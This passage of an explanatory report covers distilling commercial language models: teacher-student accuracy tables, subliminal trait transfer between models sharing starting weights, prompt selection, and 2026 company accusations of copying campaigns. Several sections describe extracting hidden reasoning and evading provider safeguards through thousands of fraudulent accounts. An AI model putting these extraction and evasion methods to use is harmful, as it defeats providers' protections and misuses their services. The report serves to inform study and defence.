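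Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the Llama student may simply have had a worse teacher. If so, few providers would use the method, because it would make the answers they sell 10% worse. This explanation doesn't show that a copier can ignore the alteration.

### Does it help to know or share the target's design?

A copier who trains on text needs to know very little about the target model. Even its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, hardly matters. One model may treat "extraction" as a single token and another as "extract" and "ion", but the copier's model can split the target's text in its own way. Knowing the tokenizer is useful mainly to a copier who also gets token probabilities, because probabilities over two different vocabularies don't match token for token.

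How well the teacher's writing suits the student can matter more. Javaheri and colleagues gave a Qwen2.5 student with 7 billion weights four different teachers:

| Teacher | Student's average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 70.0% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 80.4% |
| A 14-billion-weight model from the same family, after reinforcement learning | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76.1% |
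| Qwen3-14B | 54.4% |

The student learned as much from an improved version of itself as from a teacher twice its size. Learning from Qwen3, a newer model, made it worse than it had been without any teacher. The 2,048-token limit may partly explain this decline, because a student that learns to reason at length can run out of tokens before it answers.

*TraceForge* (2026) tries to exploit the same effect. Its generator writes reasoning in the style of the student's model family. A second model, trained to tell that family's genuine traces from generated ones, scores the result. The method doesn't try to reproduce the wording of the teacher's hidden reasoning. The paper cites an earlier method, Trace Inversion, whose synthetic traces trained students better than answers alone did, and sometimes better than the original traces did. Trace Inversion was weaker on programming, which *TraceForge*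 links to mismatched style and format.

A copier that shares the target's starting weights can pick up the target's traits even from data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a GPT-4.1 nano model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists, which contained no reference to owls, and fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4.1 nano on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

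The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If both models start from the same weights, a small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also moves the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's had moved. The student then picks up other changes the teacher had undergone, whatever the training text is about. If the models start from different weights, the same step has no such connection to how the teacher's weights changed.

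They found the same thing in a small digit classifier. The student was trained on images of noise to match only those of the teacher's outputs that stood for no digit. It still recognised more than half of the MNIST digits, provided it started from the teacher's initial weights.

Someone copying Claude or GPT doesn't have the starting weights, so hidden traits are unlikely to pass to the student in this way. The student can still pick up traits that show openly in the text, including its style and mistakes. If the target is an application built on a public model, a copier who starts from the same public weights might also pick up parts of the owner's fine-tuning that the copier's prompts didn't cover.

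### What the prompts cover

No set of prompts covers everything a language model can do. A copier targets particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often, according to the US think tank CNAS (2026).

The best-known early test is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's responses. Human raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The copies had learned ChatGPT's confident style, but tests of knowledge and programming showed that they had closed little of the gap on tasks the training data didn't cover. They did improve at one kind of factual question when the training prompts concentrated on it.

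Gudibande and colleagues concluded that improving the base model would help more than further imitation. But the student models they trained were weak by the standards of 2026, and were trained on chat rather than long reasoning. A fact such as a date transfers to the student only if a response states it, whereas a method of solving equations can work on problems that the copier never sent.

More recent results suggest that the right prompts depend on the student. Javaheri and colleagues varied the questions for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights and tested it on GSM8K:

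| Source of the questions | Accuracy on GSM8K |
| --- | --- |
| No distillation | 35.6% |
| Mixed maths problems, medium difficulty | 45.1% |
| Mixed maths problems, hard | 47.4% |
| GSM8K's own training questions | 44.4% |
| 1,000 problems from AIME, a maths competition | 43.4% |
| s1K, 1,000 varied and difficult problems | 35.0% |

Questions from the same source as the test were no better than a harder mixture, unlike in most of the image experiments. This small model learned nothing from the s1K questions. But a Qwen model with 7 billion weights averaged 79.6% over the three tests after training on s1K, and 80.1% after training on the usual, much larger set. The larger model apparently had most of the knowledge already and needed only a few examples of how to use it.

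A student model can also learn skills that the prompts didn't ask for. OpenAI's student models learned from responses to programming and defensive security tasks, and OpenAI warns that such harmless responses may teach skills that are also useful in an attack. A provider that refuses requests for attack code still can't easily refuse every request to fix a program.

Refusing all questions on a subject can still leave a copier without enough data on it. Claude Fable 5 declines cybersecurity queries, and Javaheri and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that this foiled a rival's attempt to copy the model's cybersecurity skills. The refusals also affect customers who have a legitimate reason to ask.

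Prompts matter less where a program can check the answers. A maths or coding model saves the copier some work that reinforcement learning could also do, much as the image classifiers served mainly to label data. No program can check whether an essay is persuasive or a diagnosis sensible, so the teacher's responses, or its judgments of the student's responses, are harder to replace for such tasks.

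### Which outputs copiers have sought

Company reports from 2026 give some idea of what copiers want in practice, but they are accusations by the models' owners, mostly against competitors, and outsiders can rarely check them.

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude. It claimed they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes what each company allegedly wanted. In September, OpenAI reported a campaign to copy its own models, which The Tribune summarises in *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI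 model capabilities*.

| Alleged copier | Who makes the claim | Outputs sought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic | Answers to reasoning tasks, and grades for use in reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot | Anthropic | Multi-step work with tools and code, later Claude's reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Anthropic | Multi-step programming and use of tools |
| A group that includes people associated with Moonshot | OpenAI | Hidden reasoning |

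The studies above didn't test grades, another kind of output. A copier can have the student write several answers and ask the target which is best. The target then judges the student's own text, including its typical errors, so the queries always suit the student. This method also works for tasks with no checkable answer.

The campaign OpenAI reported began on 1 July 2026 and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users tried to extract hidden reasoning with 16,000 requests. OpenAI linked over 15,000 users to similar activity and says it had stopped all of it by 28 July. It attributes a core group to individuals associated with Moonshot but says it is unclear whether one actor was behind all the activity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that, by OpenAI's account, the attempts did not necessarily succeed.

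Some copiers evidently believed that full traces were worth extra trouble. But the 16,000 requests are few compared with the millions of exchanges in Anthropic's February report, most of which seem to have targeted ordinary visible work. The comparison is rough because the two companies counted different things. Company reports may also overstate how much copying targets hidden reasoning, because attempts to extract it are easier to recognise than normal programming questions.

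Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. In a later report, described by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic claimed that Moonshot had passed on almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, or about six per account per day. A limit on each account would have caught little of this traffic.

Google also published a report on distillation in 2026. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cites it alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports and says the companies' efforts against misuse have had "mixed success". By November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, according to OKDIARIO. OpenAI reports that its attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against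 GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI ran this test itself, and the test doesn't measure how much a copier could learn from the summaries OpenAI still returns.

Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. After US agencies repeated accusations of distillation against Chinese companies in September, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. Javaheri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's developers had rebutted similar allegations about an earlier model, though the claims later resurfaced.

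The dates weaken the possibility, raised in Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026), that the July campaign helped to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released that model on 16 July, eight days before the large spikes, so only the low-volume activity of early July could have come in time. Requests after the release could have helped to train a later model.

The researchers who recovered hidden reasoning in the summer also looked for signs of copying. They gave open models 90 questions, each with the first few words of a commercial model's hidden trace. According to The Indian Express, Kimi K3 continued some of the traces much as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol had. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, an open model from the US company Thinking Machines, showed no such resemblance to Claude. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".
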